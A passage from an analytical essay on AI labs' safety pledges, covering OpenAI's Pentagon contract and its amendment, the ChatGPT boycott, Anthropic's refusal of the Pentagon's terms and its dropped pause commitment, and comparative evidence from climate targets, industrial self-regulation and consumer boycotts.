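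Leo Gao, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, publicly called the added restrictions "window dressing". Altman admitted that the deal "was definitely rushed" but said he had hoped to calm the conflict before it damaged the whole industry. He opposed the label on Anthropic, and OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every lab. He may have been sincere, but OpenAI stood to win the work that Anthropic was losing.

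### What ChatGPT's users did

American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on Saturday 28 February compared with the day before, according to Lee (2026) in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*. This figure, the best known from the public reaction, comes from the app-tracking firm Sensor Tower.

That figure is the change in daily uninstalls, not the share of users who left. If 10,000 people had deleted the app on Friday, a 295 percent rise would mean that 39,500 deleted it on Saturday. Sensor Tower did not publish the underlying numbers, so the loss could have been small or fairly large. Its average for the four days to 3 March is more useful because it shows that the protest lasted beyond Saturday. Uninstalls over those four days ran at about three times their average for the previous 30 days.

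The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell by 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday. Some of that drop was probably normal for a weekend, because Sensor Tower found only a 2 percent decline from the previous week. By Monday ChatGPT's worldwide daily users were rising again.

Claude gained more visibly. It reached first place among free apps in Apple's US App Store on 28 February, and on 2 March Americans downloaded it more often than ChatGPT for the first time. But it had begun climbing before Amodei's refusal, rising from 124th place on 28 January to twenty-odd places from the top on 22 February. Its mobile audience was also still only about one-sixtieth the size of ChatGPT's.

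A boycott campaign called QuitGPT, which had started in January over other complaints, claimed 2.5 million signatures after the deal. In *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, Alberto compared that with ChatGPT's roughly 900 million weekly users. The signers would be about 0.3 percent of them. He then considered what would happen if 10 million people left. If about one in twenty had been paying, OpenAI would lose $10 million a month. Over a year, that is 0.4 percent of the roughly $30 billion in revenue it was aiming for in 2026.

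People who join a boycott may be more likely than average to have a subscription, so that estimate could be too low. But even if all 2.5 million signers had been paying $20 a month and then cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about $600 million a year, or 2 percent of its target.

These are estimates of what a boycott could cost, and OpenAI's actual losses are unknown. It's also unclear how many people came back. Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March and don't track individuals, some of whom may have deleted the app but kept using the website. Later changes in market share can't isolate the boycott's effect either, because ChatGPT's share of American mobile users had already fallen from 69 percent to 45 percent in the year before the boycott, as rivals improved.

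### The amended contract

On 2 March, three days after announcing the deal, OpenAI published new wording for it. Altman told staff that the original agreement had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

| Subject | Wording published on 28 February | Change announced on 2 March |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | "All lawful purposes" | None |
| Surveillance of Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information, as consistent with existing law | No intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", consistent with applicable laws |
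| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The ban covers deliberate tracking or monitoring that uses such data |
| Military intelligence agencies, such as the NSA | Not excluded | The Pentagon affirmed that they would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | None |

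The new surveillance clause is considerably stronger. The earlier ban on "unconstrained" monitoring arguably permitted any monitoring that had some constraint on it, and the amendment closed that gap. It also addressed purchased data, which Amodei had used as an example of why obeying the law was not enough. Days earlier, Mulligan had told critics that OpenAI couldn't protect against a government agency buying such data. Anthropic had reportedly asked the Pentagon for a similar guarantee, and its insistence had helped cause the talks to fail (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

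Some loopholes remain. The ban covers only "intentional" surveillance and "deliberate" tracking, so the Pentagon could argue that it doesn't apply when a search for foreigners also picks up Americans. A government lawyer might also argue that the reference to applicable laws permits any lawful surveillance.

The amendment did not address weapons. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to today's laws and policies even if they change later. Charlie Bullock, the LawAI lawyer who also examined Google's contract, said this seemed true of the surveillance laws but not of the weapons policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite at any time. OpenAI's technical restriction, running the model only in the cloud, is a better protection because the model can't easily power a drone that has lost its connection.

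Nobody outside the negotiations can confirm that the two sides signed the amendment. OpenAI wrote that they had "worked together to add additional language to our agreement", which suggests that the change was complete. But Altman's memo used the future tense to describe the new wording's effect, and neither he nor OpenAI mentioned a signature. OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the whole contract, so outsiders also can't check whether another clause weakens the new one.

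If the amendment is in force, it binds the Pentagon as any contract term would, and OpenAI says it could end the agreement over a violation. Doing so would mean giving up the work and risking the treatment Anthropic got. Users and most employees could not press OpenAI to end the agreement, because they would never learn of a violation on a classified network. Only employees with security clearances might notice one, and secrecy rules would limit what they could tell others.

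Staff and users nevertheless won a real concession within days, though it's hard to tell how much each group contributed. The likely loss of revenue was small, which suggests the staff had more influence. Altman and his colleagues spent the weekend answering critics on social media, and Kahn thought some of their replies were aimed at OpenAI's own employees. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it", and nearly half a million people saw his post. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware and robotics work, resigned. She said surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got".

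The amendment also needed the Pentagon's agreement. The Pentagon had just expelled its main supplier of classified AI, so it had a strong interest in keeping the replacement. It could also give OpenAI wording on surveillance without conceding the principle it had fought Anthropic over, because the contract still permitted use for all lawful purposes.

### The quieter reception of Google's contract

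Google signed a classified contract two months later. Nolan reported that Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, thought its terms were weaker than OpenAI's on the available evidence and was disappointed that they had attracted less public and internal debate. Google faced no boycott on the scale of QuitGPT and didn't change the contract.

Google's staff stayed interested. At least as many of them signed their April letter against the contract as had signed "We Will Not Be Divided" by 28 February, so interest declined mainly among journalists and the public.

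Part of the explanation is that OpenAI's deal made a better news story. Altman had endorsed Anthropic's limits one day and accepted the Pentagon's standard the next, while the government was punishing Anthropic for refusing it. Angry users could protest in a minute by switching to Claude. Google was harder to accuse of hypocrisy because it had already withdrawn its pledge against weapons work, and it had kept its negotiations quiet. Some people who left ChatGPT in protest may have moved to Google's Gemini, whose American downloads also rose at the end of February.

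The contrast therefore doesn't cleanly measure fading attention. Sensor Tower's figures stop in early March, so the comparison rests on the impressions of people who followed both contracts. But under the cost model, Google clearly had a lower expected loss from accepting loose terms than OpenAI had. This gives labs a reason to let a rival go first and take the blame.

### Why Anthropic's limits held

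Nine months after the dispute began, Anthropic still kept both limits and still carried the label. The Pentagon got what it wanted from other suppliers but could not make Anthropic provide it. This is close to what Belfield's veto argument predicts, except that the company's leaders, rather than its engineers, held the veto.

The government penalised Anthropic for keeping a pledge, but support from users and from staff elsewhere partly offset the penalty. Its American subscription revenue from the mobile app rose by 28 percent on 27 February and by another 25 percent the next day. The cost model has no separate term for this gain, but a lab that breaks its pledge forgoes the customers it would have attracted by keeping it, so they belong on the same side of the inequality as the other losses from a breach. In the last row of the earlier table of invented figures, a lab expected to lose 40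 by breaking its pledge but faced a temptation of 20 and a penalty of 30 for keeping it, so it broke the pledge. If keeping it had also attracted customers worth 15, the lab would have had 55 to lose, against a combined temptation and penalty of 50, and would have kept the pledge.

But the rewards came too late to explain the refusal. Amodei turned the Pentagon down on 26 February, two days before Claude reached the top of the App Store. When he refused, the staff letter had only a few hundred signatures, all from people at other companies. He may have foreseen some of the support, but he could hardly have counted on it, and the government had already threatened Anthropic with the label and with a law that might force it to remove its safeguards.

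OpenAI signed with the Pentagon even though its chief executive had announced the same two limits, some of its staff wanted to defend them, and it risked offending far more users than Anthropic did. The convictions of Anthropic's leaders may explain the difference between the two companies. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This suggests some willingness to lose money over a principle, although that decision would have pleased Washington.

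The other possible explanation for why Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms is that he feared a revolt by Anthropic's employees. Many had joined because of the company's reputation for caution, and they could easily have found work elsewhere. If he had accepted, he might have faced a revolt worse than anything at OpenAI. Because he refused, no revolt took place, and it's impossible to tell how much the risk of one influenced him.

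The outside audiences probably mattered more once Amodei had refused. On 27 February Anthropic announced, in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. After that, giving in would have angered its new customers and embarrassed hundreds of people at rival labs who had signed their names in its support. These are the audience costs that Fearon described. Amodei was conciliatory about almost everything else. On 5 March he apologised for the tone of a leaked internal post about the dispute and stressed how much Anthropic had in common with the Pentagon, but he did not change his position on either limit.

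Leaders' conviction is an unreliable safeguard for pledges in general, because leaders feel more strongly about some pledges than others. Anthropic's leaders dropped the company's pause commitment, without any government asking them to, in the same month that they defied the Pentagon over these two limits.

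## Anthropic's pause commitment: who objected when it was dropped

Anthropic published the policy that ended its pause commitment on 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. No large customer is known to have asked for the change. Many who objected also thought the old commitment was unworkable. They disagreed with Anthropic largely about what a company owes to people who believed its promise.

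### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The commitment was part of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, introduced in September 2023. The policy sorted safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels. If a model gained a dangerous ability, such as helping people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have the next level of safeguards ready before going further. Otherwise it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models", as quoted by Mowshowitz.

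Anthropic first needed the third level in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a model would help with such weapons. It added filters to block dangerous answers and tightened its security, so it had no need to pause. But that month it had also made the security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, according to the list of past changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The company reasoned that so few employees could steal a model that they hardly affected the risk.

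The promise had been fairly easy to keep until then, but the next levels would have been far harder to meet. Anthropic had never fully defined them, but staff understood them to require protection against hackers working for governments. Karnofsky wrote that the company might well build models needing such protection within two years, and that he saw no way to have it ready without a pause, possibly of years, or a slowdown just as severe.

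It had also always contained an exception, which Williams and Freund traced through the versions.

| Policy | If safeguards fell behind | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Pause | Another developer had reached the same danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards |
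| 3.0, February 2026 | Decide case by case and publish the reasoning | None needed, because Anthropic promises to delay only in two narrow situations |

From October 2024, one careless rival could have released Anthropic from its promise to pause, though the company would still have had to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund found that many people nevertheless believed the pause commitment was binding, and that Anthropic did not correct them.

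### What replaced it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic will keep its existing third-level protections, but strong security against government hackers is now a recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic also promised two new kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals, which the company says are not hard commitments. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the danger from Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why the company went ahead with them.

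Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving AI that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. The first promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and the second depends on facts about competitors that Anthropic may never be able to establish.

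Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. In version 3.1, the company said it might pause in other situations too. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, the power to ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

Two changes in version 3.4 give critics more to worry about. Anthropic rewrote the threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model doesn't cross the new threshold if overall progress stays steady, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. Anthropic also stopped promising to show the complete Risk Report to all staff with regular clearance. At least 200 employees must now see it, and the others get a version with minimal cuts. LinkedIn listed 5,567 Anthropic staff that month, so the guarantee covers less than 4 percent of them. Fewer people can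 now check the published report against the full one, though a growing company has good reason to restrict its secrets.

Karnofsky's critics would expect a lab that revises a promise without much penalty to keep revising. Anthropic did keep revising, but its revisions added some constraints and removed others.

### Anthropic's case for dropping it

Karnofsky argued that a company that paused alone would achieve little. Competitors close behind would treat the pause as an opportunity, and Anthropic would look alarmist while they attracted its investors and recruits. In the new policy's words, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Karnofsky also thought that a lab that fell behind would lose influence over any general slowdown, because the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose that everyone stop.

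Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, so this argument alone can't explain why the promise made sense then and not later. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also indicated that help from governments had become less likely. The company had hoped that when a model reached a danger threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other labs to act. Instead the evidence was ambiguous, and American politicians became more interested in competitiveness. Anthropic also acknowledged that no lab had yet paused while others rushed ahead. It dropped the promise before it had to make a large sacrifice to keep it, so nobody learned how rivals or governments would have responded to a pause.

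Karnofsky also argued that a lab is tempted not to declare a danger if doing so would force it to pause. Tests for dangerous abilities leave plenty of room for this because their results can be ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing didn't prove that the risk was high, and an extensive laboratory trial didn't settle the question either. Staff have to use their judgement in such cases, and if declaring a danger could halt the company for years, they have a strong reason to decide that there isn't one.

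The events of May 2025 are consistent with this. Anthropic took the cautious view of an uncertain danger when the safeguards were manageable, which doesn't show that it would have done so if that had required a long pause. The new policy makes it easier for Anthropic to admit a danger, but its own weakness is that it also makes it easier to carry on despite the danger. Williams and Freund doubted that if Anthropic called a risk unacceptable in a Risk Report and still defended a release, it would provoke the reaction that breaking a pause commitment would have.

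### The critics' case

Anthropic's written policy allowed the company to revise it, so critics relied heavily on what employees had said. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, once told a doubter that the conditions for a pause were "very clear" and that anyone who missed them hadn't read the policy. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus. Hubinger later replied that he had meant only that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that they would never change.

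Another employee, Drake Thomas, largely accepted the criticism. He wrote that the first policy and many staff had presented "a much more ironclad view" of the commitments than now seemed sensible. He said this showed poor judgement and that he was among those at fault.

Some people may have joined Anthropic because of these assurances. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher, said the company had used the policy to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment, but he thought the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI had mattered more. He also disputed that the policy was meant to prevent regulation. Karnofsky had seen few specific accounts of who relied on the promise and how. People rarely publish their reasons for taking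 a job, so the lack of such accounts is weak evidence that few people relied on the promise, and the number who did is unknown.

Habryka also argued that a promise isn't a commitment if its maker can change it at will. Karnofsky answered that he had begun pushing for the new policy in February 2025 and that it took a year of hard work. The old promise therefore did slow the company's managers, though redrafting it and winning over colleagues seem to have held them back more than any fear of the public did.

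Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the commitment. Mowshowitz wrote that essentially nobody thought the company should pause senselessly just because it had promised to. Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and agreed with removing it, but still wanted Anthropic to be held accountable for breaking it. Courts often treat broken contracts similarly, making the party that broke the contract pay compensation instead of carrying it out.

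No court could set compensation for the dropped pledge, so the critics' main penalty was to stop believing Anthropic. Mowshowitz proposed treating anything the company calls a commitment as a statement of its current intentions. Ruben Bloom, another critic, recalled hearing from employees in 2022 that Anthropic would not push the frontier, and later that the scaling policy would keep it safe, but neither assurance lasted. Mowshowitz still credited the company for defying the Pentagon, and concluded that a stand a lab takes today deserves more trust than one it promises to take later.

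### GovAI's mixed verdict

Williams and Freund, who came closest to a neutral assessment, thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and pause, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and use its exception, which would tempt the company to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and offer something in return, which they thought was best.

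They still believed the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They worried about this less than others did, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. They thought a real pause would have been a credible warning that might have moved governments to act. If competition really makes restraint impossible for one lab, Anthropic must, by its own logic, campaign harder for regulation.

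They also suggested less demanding promises, such as minimum staffing or funding for the Roadmap's safety goals, and board approval before releasing especially capable models. Outsiders could check a staffing figure more easily than a judgement about catastrophic risk. The new policy requires independent review of a Risk Report only in narrow circumstances. They wrote that until broader outside review is possible, Anthropic will "effectively be grading its own homework".

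Williams and Freund's final verdict depended partly on whether other labs would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. By July the Future of Life Institute's panel had found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or removed commitments to pause. Those labs may have had their own reasons, but Williams and Freund had feared this pattern.

### How staff, users and customers responded

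Anthropic's staff mounted no protest like the OpenAI revolt of 2023 or the Google staff letters. Thomas felt "something like mourning or grief" for the spirit of the original policy but thought the new one was an improvement, and a colleague, Sam Bowman, also defended the change. Staff had been able to read early discussion of it since January 2025 and a near-final draft for about three months, so opponents had time to object privately.

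Many employees may have accepted Anthropic's reasoning. Five months later, 533 of them had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked for government help to prepare a slowdown for everyone. Amodei and Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, signed it too. That suggests many employees still worried about the speed of AI but did not want Anthropic to stop alone. Money could also have discouraged dissent. Habryka claimed that the senior employees who had promoted the policy were now worth at least tens of millions of dollars.

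The departures that made the news are hard to connect with Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment. One researcher who had recently left the company wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises, of which AI was only one. ArcaMax reported that he did not immediately answer a reporter's question about the new policy. In September Jacob Coxon resigned publicly, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found this more striking because Anthropic had made responsible development part of its identity. A binding pause commitment might have eased Coxon's worry about a race to superintelligence, but he left more than six months after Anthropic dropped it.

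Users showed no sign of objecting when Anthropic dropped the commitment. Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store four days later, and by March more than a million people a day were signing up, according to Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. The public may have been rewarding Anthropic for keeping a different pledge, because the surge came just as it refused the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI accepted them. It is less clear that the public overlooked the loss of the pause commitment.

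The second half is harder to establish. Only two days separated the new policy from Amodei's refusal, so the much larger number of users arriving would hide any who left over the pause commitment. Many newcomers had probably never heard of the policy, and those who had heard of it had no better alternative. Someone angry about military AI could leave ChatGPT for Claude. But the same newsletter pointed out that neither OpenAI nor DeepMind had a robust commitment against releasing a model it judged highly dangerous, so someone who cared about the pause commitment could still sensibly have downloaded Claude.

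Business customers had even less reason to object, since a pause could have delayed the next model they wanted to buy. In July they were still paying premium prices, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

Private investors weren't deterred either. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Anthropic was worth $4 billion when it made the commitment, $183 billion in September 2025 while the commitment still stood, and $380 billion when it ended. By late May 2026 the company was worth $965 billion. The title implies that Anthropic kept the promise until it became too expensive, which fits the cost model, because a pause costs more when there is more business to lose. But the figures can't show that investors wanted the promise dropped. They had invested at the $380 billion valuation twelve days before the change, and revenue and better models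 could explain the later rise.

The known harm to Anthropic was therefore a loss of trust among people who follow AI safety closely. Anthropic needed these people more in 2023, when it was small and recruited from their circles, than in 2026, when it had thousands of staff and plenty of applicants. This is a case of time inconsistency, since many of the people the promise helped attract had already joined.

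### The November statement

The most prominent objection came nine months later. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, launched *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It says that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and concludes that the company "is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety's announcement, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), named the end of the pause commitments as one of the statement's charges, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *‘Not a safe AI company’*.

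Anthropic announced the February change and defended it at length, so "quietly" is an unfair description. The word better fits some of the smaller revisions, such as the narrower security standard of May 2025.

Frank (2026) reports in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* that about 430 people had signed by the evening of 19 November. The organisers counted more than 1,000 by 24 November. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel Prize-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. They also included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI who now runs another company.

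The breadth of this coalition made news but weakens the statement as a defence of the pause commitment. Verdon's movement opposes slowing down, so he probably doesn't want the promise back, even though he signed. People who valued the promise and people who never did can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical, but restoring the old policy would not satisfy them all.

Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and also signed, made a more specific demand. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Soares (2026) was unsure whether it can be right to build a dangerous technology because others would build it less safely. But he argued that a company that does so takes on a greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. Amodei signed the letter in July and has called for mandatory government checks before release, but Soares thought he still avoided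 telling the public plainly how large the danger was.

Anthropic is not known to have replied to the statement directly. Its closest answer came in September, after Coxon resigned, when it claimed to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and cited its scaling policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* described the policy as setting out when to slow development. That was still true, but the policy now requires a delay in far fewer cases than it did in 2023. Anthropic had removed the clause that earned the policy much of its reputation, but was still benefiting from that reputation.

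The statement did no visible damage to the share sale. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its shares closed their first day 17 percent above the offer price, while American share indexes fell to seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). One day's trading can't show whether some buyers stayed away. But the accusation that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI may not put off investors, and the organisers complained that the company was presenting this work to investors as an advantage.

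### Shareholders as a new audience

The listing can't have caused the February change by itself, because Karnofsky began arguing for the change a year earlier, but it does affect the promises that remain. Anthropic set aside up to 20 percent of the shares on offer for ordinary investors, according to Revell (2026), in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Some of them may have bought shares because they admire the company's caution. But most shareholders probably want growth, and they can sell within minutes of hearing that Anthropic has delayed a model. In the cost model, this raises K, the penalty for keeping a pledge. The promise to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead looks especially vulnerable, because it would apply just when shareholders expected the largest profits.

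Anthropic has some protection against this pressure, though no costly delay has yet tested it. The company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a public mission against profit, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints some of them. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique from December 2025, argued that the trust and the board were weak and already open to investors' influence.

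Employees may become freer to object once they can sell their shares on the open market. Those with large holdings can then afford to resign, and their savings no longer have to depend on the company's success. But they may also leave for reasons unrelated to the pause commitment, and their replacements will have joined a listed company that had already dropped it.

Shareholders can also sue a company that misleads them about something important, so a safety promise may gain legal force if Anthropic repeats it to investors. This gives its lawyers a reason to prefer goals to commitments, and version 3.0 already relies more on goals. Karnofsky wanted staff to be able to describe a danger honestly without triggering a ruinous pause. But a Risk Report that describes a new model as dangerous could now lower the share price, which gives the company a new reason to play the danger down.

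## Evidence from pledges in other industries

The AI cases are few, and most have several possible explanations. Researchers in other industries have followed hundreds of companies at once, so they can find patterns that would be hard to detect among a handful of labs. These patterns apply only partly to AI, because a chemical plant or an egg buyer is one of thousands, its staff are usually easier to replace than AI researchers, and no defence ministry is competing for its products. The research below also concerns journalists, investors, regulators, consumers and campaigners, so it can't establish how well employees protect a pledge.

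### Climate targets that expired unnoticed

In 2017 the airline Finnair announced that it would make its operations about 17 percent less carbon-intensive by 2020 than they were in 2013. When 2020 came, its financial statements did not mention the target, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). Finnair had set two later targets instead, for 2025 and 2045.

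Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, measured how often companies miss their emissions targets or stop reporting on them. Using reports that companies file with CDP, the largest collector of corporate climate disclosures, they found 1,041 firms with substantial emissions targets ending in 2020. They classed a target as failed if the firm was still reporting on it in 2021 and had not reached it, and as disappeared if the firm had stopped reporting on it earlier without reaching it.

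| Outcome | Firms | Share | Firms that issued a press release on the outcome | Firms with press coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achieved | 633 | 60.8% | 12 | 48 |
| Failed | 88 | 8.5% | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 | 30.7% | 0 | 0 |

Some firms in the last row had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one. But of the firms in that row that had promised to cut total emissions, 63 percent would have missed their target, judging by their own figures. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 percent happened in 2020.

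Jiang and colleagues found no significant penalty for firms that missed their targets. Share prices did not react in the days around the news, and press sentiment, environmental ratings and the number of shareholder proposals did not get measurably worse. Yet the same firms' ratings and press had improved when they first announced their targets. The firms benefited from making the promise and lost almost nothing by breaking it, which is the time inconsistency problem when no audience penalizes them for breaking the promise.

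Of the 88 firms that failed, 26 had admitted it in their own sustainability reports. The press covered three of those 26 (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan) and none of the other 62. After the articles appeared, shares in Kraft Heinz fell by 5.8 percent and shares in FedEx by 4.2 percent, relative to their expected returns over that period. Both companies then faced environmental proposals from shareholders. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that some investors will respond to a breach if they hear about it. The weak term in the cost model was d, the chance that anyone notices a breach.

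The comparison also supports Karnofsky's worry about punishing labs that revise their promises openly. Journalists mostly learned of failures from the companies that admitted them, so mainly the honest firms risked embarrassment. Rules requiring disclosure did not obviously help. In countries with mandatory environmental reporting or a carbon price, firms met fewer of their targets because more targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggested that firms under pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, though firms in countries without these policies may have reported their successes less accurately. Firms whose greenhouse gas emissions received more press attention met their targets more often.

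The companies reported the data themselves, and those that chose to set targets already had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP. Many of the targets may also have been easy to meet. Achievement rates were highest in industries such as health care and finance, which emit relatively little.

Low attention is less of a problem when a famous AI lab makes promises with deadlines. Reporters can follow six labs but not a thousand industrial firms, and they noticed within weeks when Google released a model without its safety report. The climate findings apply better to promises that outsiders can't easily measure, such as OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its computing power. They also apply better to promises that a lab can narrow through a change deep inside a long policy, as Anthropic did with its security standard.

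Investors may also dislike a promise because they believe the company will keep it. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall when a company set a target. Prices fell further when the company's disclosures were more credible, and the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions most. Their earlier paper found no significant reaction, but that test covered only 90 firms.

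This is relevant to K, the penalty for keeping a pledge. If AI investors behave the same way, a vague safety goal will cost a lab less than a convincing promise to delay a model. Jiang and colleagues gave two reasons why firms still set targets and followed through. Firms benefited later, when governments regulated emissions, and some executives' pay depended on environmental goals. A lab could similarly tie managers' bonuses to its safety commitments, giving them a reason to keep a promise even after outsiders stopped checking.

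### Inspections work better than threats

Some American factories promise regulators that they will look for and report their own violations. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied when industrial sites covered by the federal Clean Air Act kept that promise. Sites were more likely to keep it if regulators watched them closely, and if the sites had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor compliance records were significantly less likely to keep it.

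A manager who promises under threat may mainly want the regulator to go away, which filing the promise achieves. But regulators probably threaten the sites they already distrust, so differences between the sites may explain part of the result. Short and Toffel still wrote that self-regulation can't replace ordinary enforcement.

In the cost model, inspections raise d, and Short thought outsiders could help raise it too. Ruvinsky's *Virtue or Else* quotes Short as saying that activists "can provide another set of eyeballs".

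A promise can also reduce the scrutiny that makes it work. Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that sites that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and that regulators then scrutinised them less. The evidence for both effects was strong only among sites with clean records. Regulators seem to have relaxed mainly where a site's record justified it, unlike the rating agencies that rewarded climate targets and then ignored the results.

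The findings about threats apply only loosely to AI. Labs made their promises to the White House in 2023 and 2026 under some threat, and if labs resemble factories, those promises need closer checking than ones a lab volunteers. But a factory faced a specific penalty under an existing law, while the labs feared losing contracts or facing new laws that Congress might never pass.

The finding about inspections is more useful, and it points to a gap in the oversight of AI labs. Factory inspectors could compare a site's conduct with legal limits on pollution. Most AI pledges go beyond the law, so there are no such limits to check them against, and government testers see a model only if the lab hands it over. The outside assessors now starting work at OpenAI are closer to inspectors, but OpenAI decides what they can see and for how long. California's law requires large developers to follow their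 published safety frameworks, which gives regulators a firmer standard to check against.

### Which boycotted companies gave way

Brayden King, who studies social movements at Northwestern University, examined in 2008 which boycotts won concessions from companies, and summarised the result in *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011). Boycotts were most likely to succeed when the media covered them heavily, and coverage had a stronger effect on companies whose reputation had recently declined. King concluded that the most important mechanism was "their ability to damage corporate reputations".

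The 2011 paper studied American boycotts from 1990 to 2005. Religious complaints were the most common cause, at 23 percent, followed by racial discrimination at 13 percent and the environment at 11 percent. Earlier studies that King cites estimate that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. The rate for all boycotts is probably lower, since many attract little notice.

Many concessions did little to disrupt the company's business. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement it considered racially stereotyped. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes the group found offensive, and after two months the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on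 television". Neither company had to give up a main line of business. That success rate is therefore weak evidence about whether a boycott could make a lab abandon a large defence contract or delay its best model.

King's work shows that lost sales are a poor measure of C, the loss an audience can impose. The ChatGPT boycott may be another example, although OpenAI's employees were also objecting at the time.

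The 2011 paper also examined what made boycotts damaging. Large companies were more vulnerable to falling share prices and bad press, while companies with spare resources could better protect their share prices. A good reputation shielded a company's shares at first but attracted more coverage. Demonstrations and celebrity endorsements of a boycott also brought coverage, and continuing coverage pushed share prices down further. The leading AI labs are large and famous enough to attract the press, but unlike most of the companies King studied, they have enormous sums from investors to spend and are gaining users so fast that new customers can quickly replace the ones who leave.

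King has since wondered whether boycotts are losing force because there are so many. He suggested that companies might do better to "wait it out", since people "can't pay attention to any single controversy for very long", according to the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research. One DeepMind researcher suspected that Google was relying on this with its classified contract.

King and McDonnell (2015), in *Good Firms, Good Targets*, found that companies which cultivated a socially responsible image were more likely to face boycotts. They argue that such an image raises expectations, so bad behaviour stands out, and that activists want the publicity of targeting a well-regarded company. PauseAI's choice of Google and the November statement against Anthropic both fit this pattern. The effect gives people more leverage over labs that advertise their caution, but it may also lead those labs'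 managers to advertise it less.

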